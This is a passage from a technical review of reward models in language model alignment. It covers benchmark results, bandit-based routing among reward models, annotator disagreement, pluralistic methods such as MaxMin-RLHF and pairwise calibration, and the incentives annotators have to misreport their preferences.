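
*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 family had the highest average score, 84.1.

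| Domain | What earns a high score | Overall leader | Best in domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 87.2 (LMUnit, Qwen version) |
| Precise instructions | Checking constraints such as avoiding a letter | 66.3 | 66.3 (the leader) |
| Maths | Finding the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Safety | Judging when to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 | 96.9 (an older Skywork model) |
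| Focus | Spotting off-topic answers | 98.4 | 98.4 (the leader) |
| Ties | Treating equally valid answers alike | 81.2 | 90.6 (LMUnit, Llama version) |

No reward model scores highest in every domain. Using the best model in each domain would give an average of 88.2, about 4 points above the best single model, and nearly all of that gain comes from maths and ties. A router could gain more by also choosing well for each prompt within a domain, but it would have to do so without seeing the answers.

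Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to see where such differences come from. One collection of comparisons helped most with focus and safety, and another helped most with factuality. Training on both together gave a higher average than training on either alone for every base model, which favours pooling. On maths, the base model mattered far more than the comparisons, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Pooling comparisons can't remove differences between base models, so the maths result is a better argument for routing.

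### LASeR: routing as a bandit problem

A developer who doesn't know which reward model suits which prompt can try them during training and observe the results. This is a contextual bandit problem. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on language model agents, gives the usual definition. In each round, a learner observes a context, chooses an action (an "arm"), and receives a reward for that action alone. Because it doesn't observe the rewards the other arms would have given, it must balance exploitation (choosing the arm with the best results so far) against exploration (trying arms it knows less about).

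Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat each reward model as an arm and the prompts as the context. For each batch of 16 prompts, their method chooses one reward model. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen model scores them, and the scores determine which response is preferred in each of ten sampled pairs. The policy then trains on those pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses only the verdicts and needs no scores. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the DPO loss is

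$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier version of the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The bandit's payoff is the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On reasoning tasks, the loss has an extra term for the probability of the chosen response.

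To choose a model, LASeR uses an established algorithm called LinUCB. If $c$ is the average embedding of the batch's prompts (a list of numbers that represents their content), LinUCB picks the reward model $k$ with the largest value of

$$c^\top\hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$$

The first term is the predicted payoff, learned from the reward model's earlier batches. The second is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the matrix $A_k$ accumulates data from similar prompts. The algorithm can therefore choose a reward model with a mediocre predicted payoff for a batch if it has seldom tried that model on similar prompts.

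Nguyen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with a pool of four 7-billion-parameter reward models. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

| How the training pairs got their labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of all four models' raw scores | 73.7% |
| Random model for each batch | 74.7% |
| Highest-ranked model on RewardBench | 74.9% |
| Best single model in hindsight | 75.1% |
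| All four models, keeping the pairs on which they most agreed | 75.4% |
| LASeR | **76.3%** |

LASeR beats averaging the reward models' scores by 2.7 points, but it beats the ensemble that compares rankings by only about a third as much. The raw scores were log-probabilities from four different language models, so averaging them was a weak baseline, and even choosing a model at random did better.

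On open-ended requests, GPT-4o preferred LASeR's policy to one trained with the highest-ranked reward model in 56 percent of cases, and to one trained on average scores in 73 percent. LASeR used one reward model for about half of the maths requests, but used two others more often for creative writing, in line with the models' strengths on RewardBench. The researchers had sorted these requests so that each batch came from a single category, which helped LASeR. On school maths problems, training with LASeR took half as long as training on average scores.

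### BayesianRouter: learning the models' strengths in advance

LASeR starts with no information about the reward models and chooses one for a whole batch. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) addresses both problems with BayesianRouter, which chooses a reward model for each pair of responses.

Its first stage takes place before the policy trains. Wu and Lu ran four reward models on 50,402 comparisons with known labels and recorded which models agreed with each label. A small language model with 135 million parameters then learned to turn each prompt and pair of responses into an embedding $h$. Each reward model $n$ has an embedding $e_n$ of its own, and the product $h^\top e_n$ estimates how well it will judge that pair. For every comparison that model $n$ got right and model $m$ got wrong, training minimises

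$$-\log\sigma\big(h^\top e_n - h^\top e_m\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but it compares reward models instead of responses. Comparisons that all four models got right, or all got wrong, don't show which model is better. A second output is still trained on them to predict whether each model will be correct.

In the second stage, during policy training, the router assumes that the payoff from using model $n$ is $w_n^\top h$ plus noise, where $w_n$ is an unknown list of weights. It starts with a prior probability distribution over $w_n$ centred on $e_n$. For each new pair, it uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one random value of $w_n$ for every model and uses the model with the highest resulting payoff. Suppose the predicted payoffs are 0.6 for one model and 0.5 for another, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The second model's sampled payoff will be higher about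 a third of the time. As evidence accumulates, the standard deviations shrink and the router explores less.

The chosen model labels the pair, the policy trains on it with DPO, and the router updates only its distribution for that model. The score used in the update is the batch's average DPO loss minus the loss on this pair, again rescaled to between 0 and 1. Wu and Lu set the prior variance to 0.02 and the noise variance to 1, so the prior carries as much weight as 50 observations of the same kind of pair when the embedding has length 1.

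They trained a Llama 3 policy with four small reward models, three of which had between 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. The first three columns give win rates against the starting policy, and the last two give accuracy on school maths and on multiple-choice exam questions.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for that benchmark | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
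| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote, less weight on contested pairs | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter, first stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter, second stage only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
| BayesianRouter | **63.2** | **58.8** | **66.2** | **75.7** | **57.4** |

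BayesianRouter came first on all five benchmarks, but it led the best single model by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. The largest lead, on MT-Bench, was two of 80 prompts. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points. The router's consistent lead across benchmarks is more persuasive than any one result. A developer also wouldn't know in advance which single model was best and could do much worse by choosing poorly, with the weakest of the four scoring 56.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

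Neither stage alone reliably beat the best single model. The prior contributed more than the online learning. Combining them this way also worked better than training the two routers separately and averaging their outputs, which scored 61.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

In Wu and Lu's experiments, LASeR did worse than a plain majority vote on every benchmark, which casts doubt on the earlier claim that routing beats ensembles. They found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. Their shorter training may also have put LASeR at a disadvantage, since they made only one pass over the data, whereas the payoffs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments took six to eight rounds to stabilise.

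Choosing one reward model for each prompt saves computation more than memory, because every model in the pool must be ready for use. When Wu and Lu timed BayesianRouter with eight reward models, those models occupied seven of the eight processors and the policy used the other. BayesianRouter was still much faster than a majority vote.

### Where the router's standard comes from

A router learns which reward model best predicts the labels that some annotator pool gave its training data. On maths, this is harmless if the labels are correct. On the medicine question, the choice of pool determines which model the router picks. A router trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons would learn to use the helpfulness model, since the harmlessness model does worse than chance on them, and one trained on the harmlessness comparisons would learn to use the harmlessness model. A router trained on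 both sets could learn which kinds of prompt belong to which pool, much as a pooled reward model does, but it would have the same difficulty with prompts that could belong to either. Routing helps when one model is more competent than another, but it offers no way to weigh two competent models that apply different standards.

Choosing a model for each pair can also produce contradictory labels. The helpfulness model ranks the detailed answer above the brief one, and the brief one above the refusal. If the router uses it for those two pairs but uses the harmlessness model to compare the refusal with the detailed answer, the refusal ranks higher and the three labels form a cycle.

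The router is itself a trained model, so it can encounter inputs outside its training distribution. Wu and Lu tested the first stage on held-out comparisons from one of its two training sources and on RewardBench 2. They kept only pairs that at least one reward model judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100 percent.

| Source of labels | Held-out comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Maths part | Precise-instructions part |
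|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for that column | 81.4% | 87.7% | **90.1%** | **70.9%** |
| Majority vote | 83.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 67.7% |
| Random model | 79.8% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Router | **90.3%** | **87.9%** | 86.8% | 65.6% |

The router beat the best single model by 9 points on familiar data, but by only 0.3 points on RewardBench 2, or about eight of 2,939 pairs. One of the four models was the best at both maths and precise instructions, but the router didn't take advantage of this, and on precise instructions it did slightly worse than choosing at random. An encoder almost four times as large raised the overall figure by only 0.1 points. Developers can't rely on a router trained this way to handle unfamiliar prompts.

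### What the online feedback measures

Online learning is meant to correct such errors, but no human judges the new responses during training, and both methods use the policy's own loss instead. Before the policy updates on a pair, the DPO loss can take only two values, depending on which response the reward model prefers. If the policy has shifted towards one response by a margin of 1 (after multiplying by $\beta$), the loss is 0.31 when the reward model prefers that response and 1.31 when it prefers the other. The payoff therefore largely measures whether the reward model agrees with the policy. If a policy has begun to refuse questions about medicine, a harmlessness model that favours refusals will get high payoffs, and the router will use it more.

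Wu and Lu acknowledge that the payoff may favour "easy" reward models that agree with a flawed policy. They reply that exploration keeps changing the policy, which should raise the loss of such a model. They also argue that good reward models rank responses consistently, which makes their rankings easier to learn. This second argument is weak because a reward model that always prefers the longer response is also consistent.

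Some evidence suggests that the signal is useful anyway. Nguyen and colleagues found that even before this training, their policy usually gave a slightly higher probability to the better response in RewardBench pairs, so agreement with the policy is weak evidence of being right. When they replaced the loss with a payoff based on whether the chosen and rejected answers were correct, average accuracy surprisingly fell from 76.2 to 73.9 percent. This may be because the two answers are often both right or both wrong, which leaves the bandit with nothing to learn from.

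In Wu and Lu's experiments, the signal added little. They replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs as if the policy had written them, so they could check each label. The online stage alone labelled 85.7 percent of pairs correctly, the same as a majority vote. Adding it to the first stage raised accuracy from 87.9 to 88.2 percent. A better payoff, which compared the chosen model's loss with the average loss across all four, raised the accuracy of the online stage alone to 87.7 percent, but it required calling all four models, which removed the saving from calling only one. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a bandit might wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

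### From verdicts to scores

Routing by verdict avoids one difficulty of the other approaches, because only one reward model judges each pair, and doubling its scores or adding an offset $C(x)$ doesn't change the label. Reinforcement learning on the scores would lose part of this protection, since a model with larger gaps between its scores would change the policy more on its prompts than another model would on the rest. The offsets would also matter if different models scored responses to the same prompt.

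Wu and Lu suggest that their method could work with scores, but they tested it only with DPO. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a related system that offers one way around the problem. The system sends a pair to a more expensive language model when the reward model's uncertainty is high, and it runs reinforcement learning on rewards reconstructed from pairwise verdicts.

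A router that picks the most accurate reward model may pick the wrong one for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. They found that the policy's quality dropped sharply when it and the reward model came from different base models or had different training prompts, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that, in early experiments, labelling data with the top model on RewardBench 2 produced significantly worse policies.

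## Disagreement among annotators: error or difference in values

Reward models and routers learn from labels that mark one response as better. The annotators behind a label have often disagreed, and a developer can interpret their disagreement as error or as a difference in values.

When annotators disagree, they may all be trying to apply the same standard, with some getting it wrong because they rush or overlook a mistake. Averaging then works well. If each annotator independently picks the better response 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of five picks it 84 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 92 percent. But a 70–30 split may also mean that people want different responses, because they value different things or understand the request differently. Asking more people then measures the split more precisely without shrinking it, and following the majority favours one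 group without recording the disagreement.

Random error and a difference in values can both split annotators 70:30, so a single round of comparisons cannot tell them apart. But an annotator who errs at random will switch sides on similar pairs, while one with stable preferences will not. Testing this requires a record of who made each judgement, which many datasets lack.

### What annotators disagree about

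In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference, which was true of 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

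The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
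| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The disagreements in the last row are plausibly noise around a shared standard, with some annotators missing an error or giving it less weight. Most of the other rows describe differences in taste, and the most common dispute, over length, hardly involves moral values. When a task is underspecified, even people with identical values can disagree. They may guess differently at what a user wants from the request to "pretend you are a postgresql server", and a clarifying question would settle it. The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. The researchers' own agreement on the causes was moderate,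 with a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset and found that the models did not do this. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

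The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify divided pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random divided pair above a random undivided one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every model that outputs a single score did worse than guessing, at 0.40 to 0.49, including those trained on every individual label. Models that predict a spread of scores did somewhat better. One that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, and a new version of the mean-and-variance model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The original mean-and-standard-deviation version of distributional preference learning reached 0.55 and 0.57, but it was more than 10 points less accurate than the other two at predicting preferences.

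### Groups and the people inside them

If disagreement reflects values, ratings might vary with traits such as gender or politics. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

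Agreement on toxicity was also low within each of the six groups tested, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the researchers fine-tuned language models on each group's ratings, the models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so the choice of group affected toxicity much less than fine-tuning itself did.

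Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each response by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using one randomly chosen rating by 0.146. Keeping only unanimous cases lowered it by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement carries information and that developers should preserve it. These results are evidence against taking majority votes or discarding contested cases, but averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Averaging also did much better than using one random rating per response, as we would expect if disagreement were noise. Because the test counted lower toxicity as success for everyone, it could not show whether any group's views were preserved.

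Annotators may also seem to disagree because they accept several answers but are forced to choose one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both dates are defensible. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 locally relevant prompts. Three participants marked each of a prompt's three responses as acceptable or not. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of them accepted.

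That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have given two or more responses majority approval on about 80 percent of prompts. The case for coherent local viewpoints therefore depends on the reasons participants wrote down. Participants may also accept two answers and still all prefer the same one, so accepting both is not the same as disagreeing about them. The study does show that a comparison dataset cannot distinguish a bad response from an acceptable runner-up.

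Evidence from larger populations is broader but less specific about causes. According to Chua and colleagues' summary, PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, shows that preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. Together, these studies make it implausible that disagreement on open-ended prompts is pure noise, but they give little support to the idea that each demographic group has one set of values.

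### Splits that separate training hides

Even when annotator pools are kept separate, a pool's reward model can hide disagreement within that pool, because it gives each answer a single score. Suppose 100 people in a helpfulness pool compare the detailed and brief answers about old medicine, and 60 always want detail while 40 always want brevity. A reward model trained on all their choices scores the detailed answer $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41 points, higher, just as it would if all 100 people chose detail 60% of the time.

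No rule for combining the pools can now recover the split. Five copies of the model trained with different seeds would all give a gap of about 0.41, so an ensemble would have no disagreement to penalise. Best-of-n selection would choose the detailed answer over the brief one every time. If the two answers started out equally likely, reinforcement learning with $\lambda = 0.1$ would produce a policy that gives the detailed one 98 percent of the time. If the developer had first reduced each set of five judgements to a majority vote, 68 percent of the labels would favour detail and the gap would grow to 0.77. A second pool with the same 60:40 split would produce a model that agrees with the first, and the developer might mistake this for a consensus among annotators.

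Differences between pools can look like differences between people when they come from the instructions. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict even though the two pools shared some workers, because the workers were answering different questions. Similarly, in Ali and colleagues' study, 21 percent of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware also received a toxic rating. A developer could separate the two causes by having some annotators from each pool do the other pool's task.

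Vague instructions can also create disagreement among annotators in the same pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably judge this by company policy, community standards or personal opinion. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains why annotators so often disagree. Disagreement of this kind would reflect neither carelessness nor a difference in values, and clearer instructions would reduce it.

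### Raising the worst-off group's score

The best argument for keeping groups of annotators apart is that a pooled model can predict a minority's preferences worse than chance. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of annotators by giving GPT-4 conflicting preferences, then trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two. When the groups were equal in size, the model's accuracy was 67 percent for one and 70 percent for the other. When one group outnumbered the other 10 to 1, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority.

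Their alternative trains one reward model per group and maximises the average score of the group that is doing worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. The method does not need to know who belongs to which group, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person. It starts with as many reward models as there are assumed groups. It assigns each annotator to the model that makes that person's choices most probable, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. Policy training then proceeds in steps. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score.

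In a test with 60 simulated annotators, the MaxMin method assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. On one pair of groups, the resulting policy beat the starting policy 57.5 percent of the time by the first group's standard and 60 percent by the second's. A policy trained with a single reward model won 56 and 52 percent of the time when the groups were mixed evenly, and 55 and 45 percent when they were mixed 10 to 1. The even mixture is the fairer comparison because the MaxMin annotators were evenly divided. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, and real annotators would not divide as neatly as a language model following two opposed instructions.

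Separate reward models are unreliable for groups with few comparisons, which are the groups that most need them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) reports that, in a film-review task, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 percent before the two groups did roughly equally well. The paper proposes learning a set of features from everyone's data, then using each group's own data only to learn the weights on those features, much like a shared network with several heads. When the minority made up 1 percent of the film-review data, this raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true rewards. On school maths, the minority's score rose from 0.14 to 0.29 at a 5 percent share, but separate models did slightly better at 15 and 20 percent. Sharing features seems to help most when a group has very little data.

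Maximising the lowest group's score can give one group a veto, leaving most people much worse off to help a few slightly. If 95 percent of people value one response at 9 and another at 2, while the remaining 5 percent value them at 1 and 2, the rule favours the second response. MaxMin-RLHF softens this by comparing each group's average over all prompts, so a group can lose on one prompt and gain on another.

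The MaxMin rule does not always favour the group with the most at stake, either. In the college-advice example, high-income students value the grant response at 0 and the other advice at 1, while low-income students value the grant response at 10 and the other advice at 0. Without a KL penalty, the MaxMin policy mentions the grant in only one response out of 11, because low-income students value it so highly that this is enough to bring their average up to the high-income group's, at 0.91. Mentioning the grant more often would make the high-income group the worst off, although mentioning it every time would raise the population average to 2.0.

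Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy would spread its probability most evenly over possible responses. Roughly, this is the group whose scores differ least from one response to the next. Both people with mild preferences and careless annotators would have such scores, so favoring the worst-off group could give the most influence to the group with the least clear view. Comparing groups' average scores also assumes that the scores share a zero and a unit, which annotators' comparisons of responses do not provide.

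### Reward models that vote like the annotators

The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests that demographic labels are a crude way to divide annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that one person's preferences vary with context. Their method therefore uses only the share of annotators who chose each response, without grouping or identifying the annotators.

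Their method trains several reward models, gives each a weight $\alpha_j$, and treats each as a voter. The weighted share of votes for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if model $j$ scores $y_1$ higher and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share matches the share of people who prefer $y_1$, on every pair. For the pool split 60 to 40, two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough, one favouring detail and the other brevity.

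Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but a small approximate one always exists. For example, a set that exactly copied the preferences of 25 randomly drawn annotators would have an expected squared error in the vote share of at most 0.01, however large the population. In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train the first model to predict the observed vote shares and each later model to predict the remaining error, readjusting all the weights after each addition.

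Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight models, each with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They treat each model as a voter and count only the order of its scores, because order largely determines what a policy learns. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single voter, which always sides with the majority and so has a squared error of 0.16 on a pair that annotators split 60:40. This is a low bar in one respect, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 0.41 implies a 60 percent share and has no calibration error on that pair. But training a policy on that gap turns the 60 percent preference into near certainty.

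The method therefore preserves disagreement only if the developer trains a separate policy on each reward model and keeps the policies separate in deployment. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Merging the votes into a single score and selecting the highest-scoring answer would again give everyone the majority's answer.

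Matching vote shares also doesn't recover the real groups of annotators. If half the annotators prefer detailed answers and half prefer a formal tone, the shares don't show whether these are the same people. A calibrated set of reward models could therefore include one that rewards both detail and formality when no annotator prefers both. Vote shares on pairs of responses don't determine how many people would rank a given response first among several.

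### Selecting reward models without group labels

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) also work without group labels, but start from individual comparisons. They treat each comparison as a separate objective and look for reward models that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more. They prove that if annotators make no errors, the ideal policy for every hidden group is Pareto-optimal.

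They find such models with a procedure called lexicase selection. It begins with many candidate reward models, which for language tasks differ only in the last layer. The procedure puts the comparisons in random order and goes through them one by one, discarding every candidate that ranks the pair differently from the annotator. If all the remaining candidates would fail, it discards none. When one candidate is left, or the comparisons run out, it saves a survivor and starts again with a new order. After enough rounds, it adds small random changes to the saved models and repeats the process.

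The random order protects minorities. If everyone in the 60:40 pool made the same number of comparisons, a comparison from the minority would come first in 40 percent of the rounds, so a candidate that suits the minority can survive even though its overall accuracy is lower. An ordinary training loss would favour the single model that best fitted the whole pool.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on Siththaranjan and colleagues' pairs of safe and harmful responses. The selected models' average score was higher for the harmful response in 17.6 percent of pairs, compared with 25.1 percent for a single pooled model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.1 percent. Ranking by the 10th percentile of the models' scores put the harmful response first in 15.0 percent of pairs, slightly worse than the 13.4 percent that categorical distributional preference learning had achieved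 with its cautious rule.

The proof assumes that labels contain no errors, which is a serious limitation. The procedure treats a mistaken label as an objective like any other, and a model that satisfies it can be Pareto-optimal, so the procedure may preserve careless annotators' mistakes along with minority views. Some Pareto-optimal models will also match nobody's preferences across all prompts, because they satisfy one group on some prompts and another group on the rest.

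### Incentives to misreport

When annotators' choices decide whose preferences count, some annotators may gain by misstating their preferences. In pooled training, someone who mildly prefers brief answers, and would honestly choose them 60 percent of the time, gains influence by choosing them every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training that ignores annotators' identities is open to this kind of manipulation.

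Giving each group its own model changes which lie helps annotators most, but they can still gain by lying. In the college example, the low-income students could pretend to value the grant at 1 instead of 10 by choosing it less consistently. The MaxMin policy would then mention the grant half the time instead of one time in 11, and the average value they actually get would rise from 0.91 to 5. The high-income students' average would fall to 0.5.

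Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average welfare both reward misreporting. With the second method, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Removing the incentive to misreport altogether can greatly reduce average welfare. A method is strategyproof if annotators always do best by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed outcomes. A method that follows one annotator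 can ignore everyone else's preferences, and a method limited to two outcomes may have only worthless ones to choose from.

One method aims for approximate honesty from annotators by estimating a separate set of reward parameters for each one, taking the median of each parameter, and choosing a policy using cautious estimates. If five people's weights on a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the last person reports 100 instead, the mean jumps from 4 to 22 but the median stays at 3. The method assumes varied comparisons from every annotator and a policy that can adjust each feature independently, which are strong assumptions. Taking the median also discards the information that separate groups were meant to preserve. If 60 people have a weight of 1 on detail and 40 have a weight of −1, the median is 1 and the minority has no influence.

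How much strategic lying matters depends on who the annotators are. Paid workers who will never use the product have little reason to lie strategically, while members of an interest group whom a developer has invited to represent their community have much more.

### Evidence or a say

Whether a developer should average, protect the worst off or preserve the split depends partly on why the annotators' judgements count. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to check. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision should count because of whom they represent and not because it is likely to be correct.

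| Role | Coyne's example | What to do with a split |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Treat it as noise; a majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Treat it as noise; a majority vote is defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | Are offensive words from popular music offensive to reproduce? | Keep the percentages, because they are the finding |
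| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Use a procedure that people have reason to accept as fair |

Annotators' roles also determine whom to recruit and how to check their work. InstructGPT's developers stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with their own labels. The screening made sense for that purpose, and a rule protecting dissenting annotators would not have. If annotators are meant to represent the public, the same screening removes the people whose disagreement matters. High agreement is a sensible test when annotators provide evidence about facts, but a poor one when they represent the public, because they then have no reason to be unanimous.

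MaxMin-RLHF is easiest to justify as a way of sharing authority. It is harder to justify for a factual question such as a medication dosage, because a group that was wrong could pull the answer towards its mistake. But calling a cluster of crowdworkers a "minority" doesn't give them authority over anyone. Coyne argues that annotators can plausibly gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. Simulated annotators and workers recruited for convenience do not meet the first condition. Pairwise calibration suits evidence about a community's views because it aims to reproduce the observed percentages, but those percentages describe the community only if the sample represents it.

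A single comparison can involve several roles. In the medicine example, whether a drug is safe to flush is a factual question for people with relevant knowledge. The length of the answer is a matter of style, which Coyne would mostly leave to the developer. Perhaps the public should have a say in how much risk of misuse to accept in exchange for useful advice. An annotator who picks the best response answers all three questions at once, so the reward model is trained on the choice without any record of which consideration decided it.

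Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements on each dimension separately, with different annotators and different rules. This is an argument for separate reward models, but it differs from the usual ones because it divides the data by the kind of question as well as by who answered it. The scores must still be combined into a single training signal. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal does not settle how to weight them, and that someone must first decide whether the weights should be set by the developer's judgement, by evidence or by a representative body.

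## How well reward models transfer to new prompts and new annotators

Every component of a combined reward model has to score text that its own annotators never judged. The harmlessness model in the medicine example, for instance, learned from red-teaming conversations but must score a household question. That score can be unreliable because the prompts are new, because the responses come from another language model or from a policy that training has changed, or because the people whose preferences count are new or are following different instructions. These problems call for, respectively, more varied prompts, fresh judgements of the policy's current responses, and different annotators.

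With a weighted sum, the log-sigmoid rule or an ensemble, every component scores every prompt, so these methods depend heavily on transfer to new prompts. A gate or router depends on it less because each component mostly scores prompts like those it was trained on, although the router itself must handle new prompts. A pooled model has trained on every pool's prompts and depends more on transfer between annotators. If only one pool judged a kind of prompt, the model uses that pool's judgements to represent every annotator's. Routing has the same weakness, since the whole score is based on one pool's standard. New responses are a problem for every approach because reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.

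### New prompts and new responses

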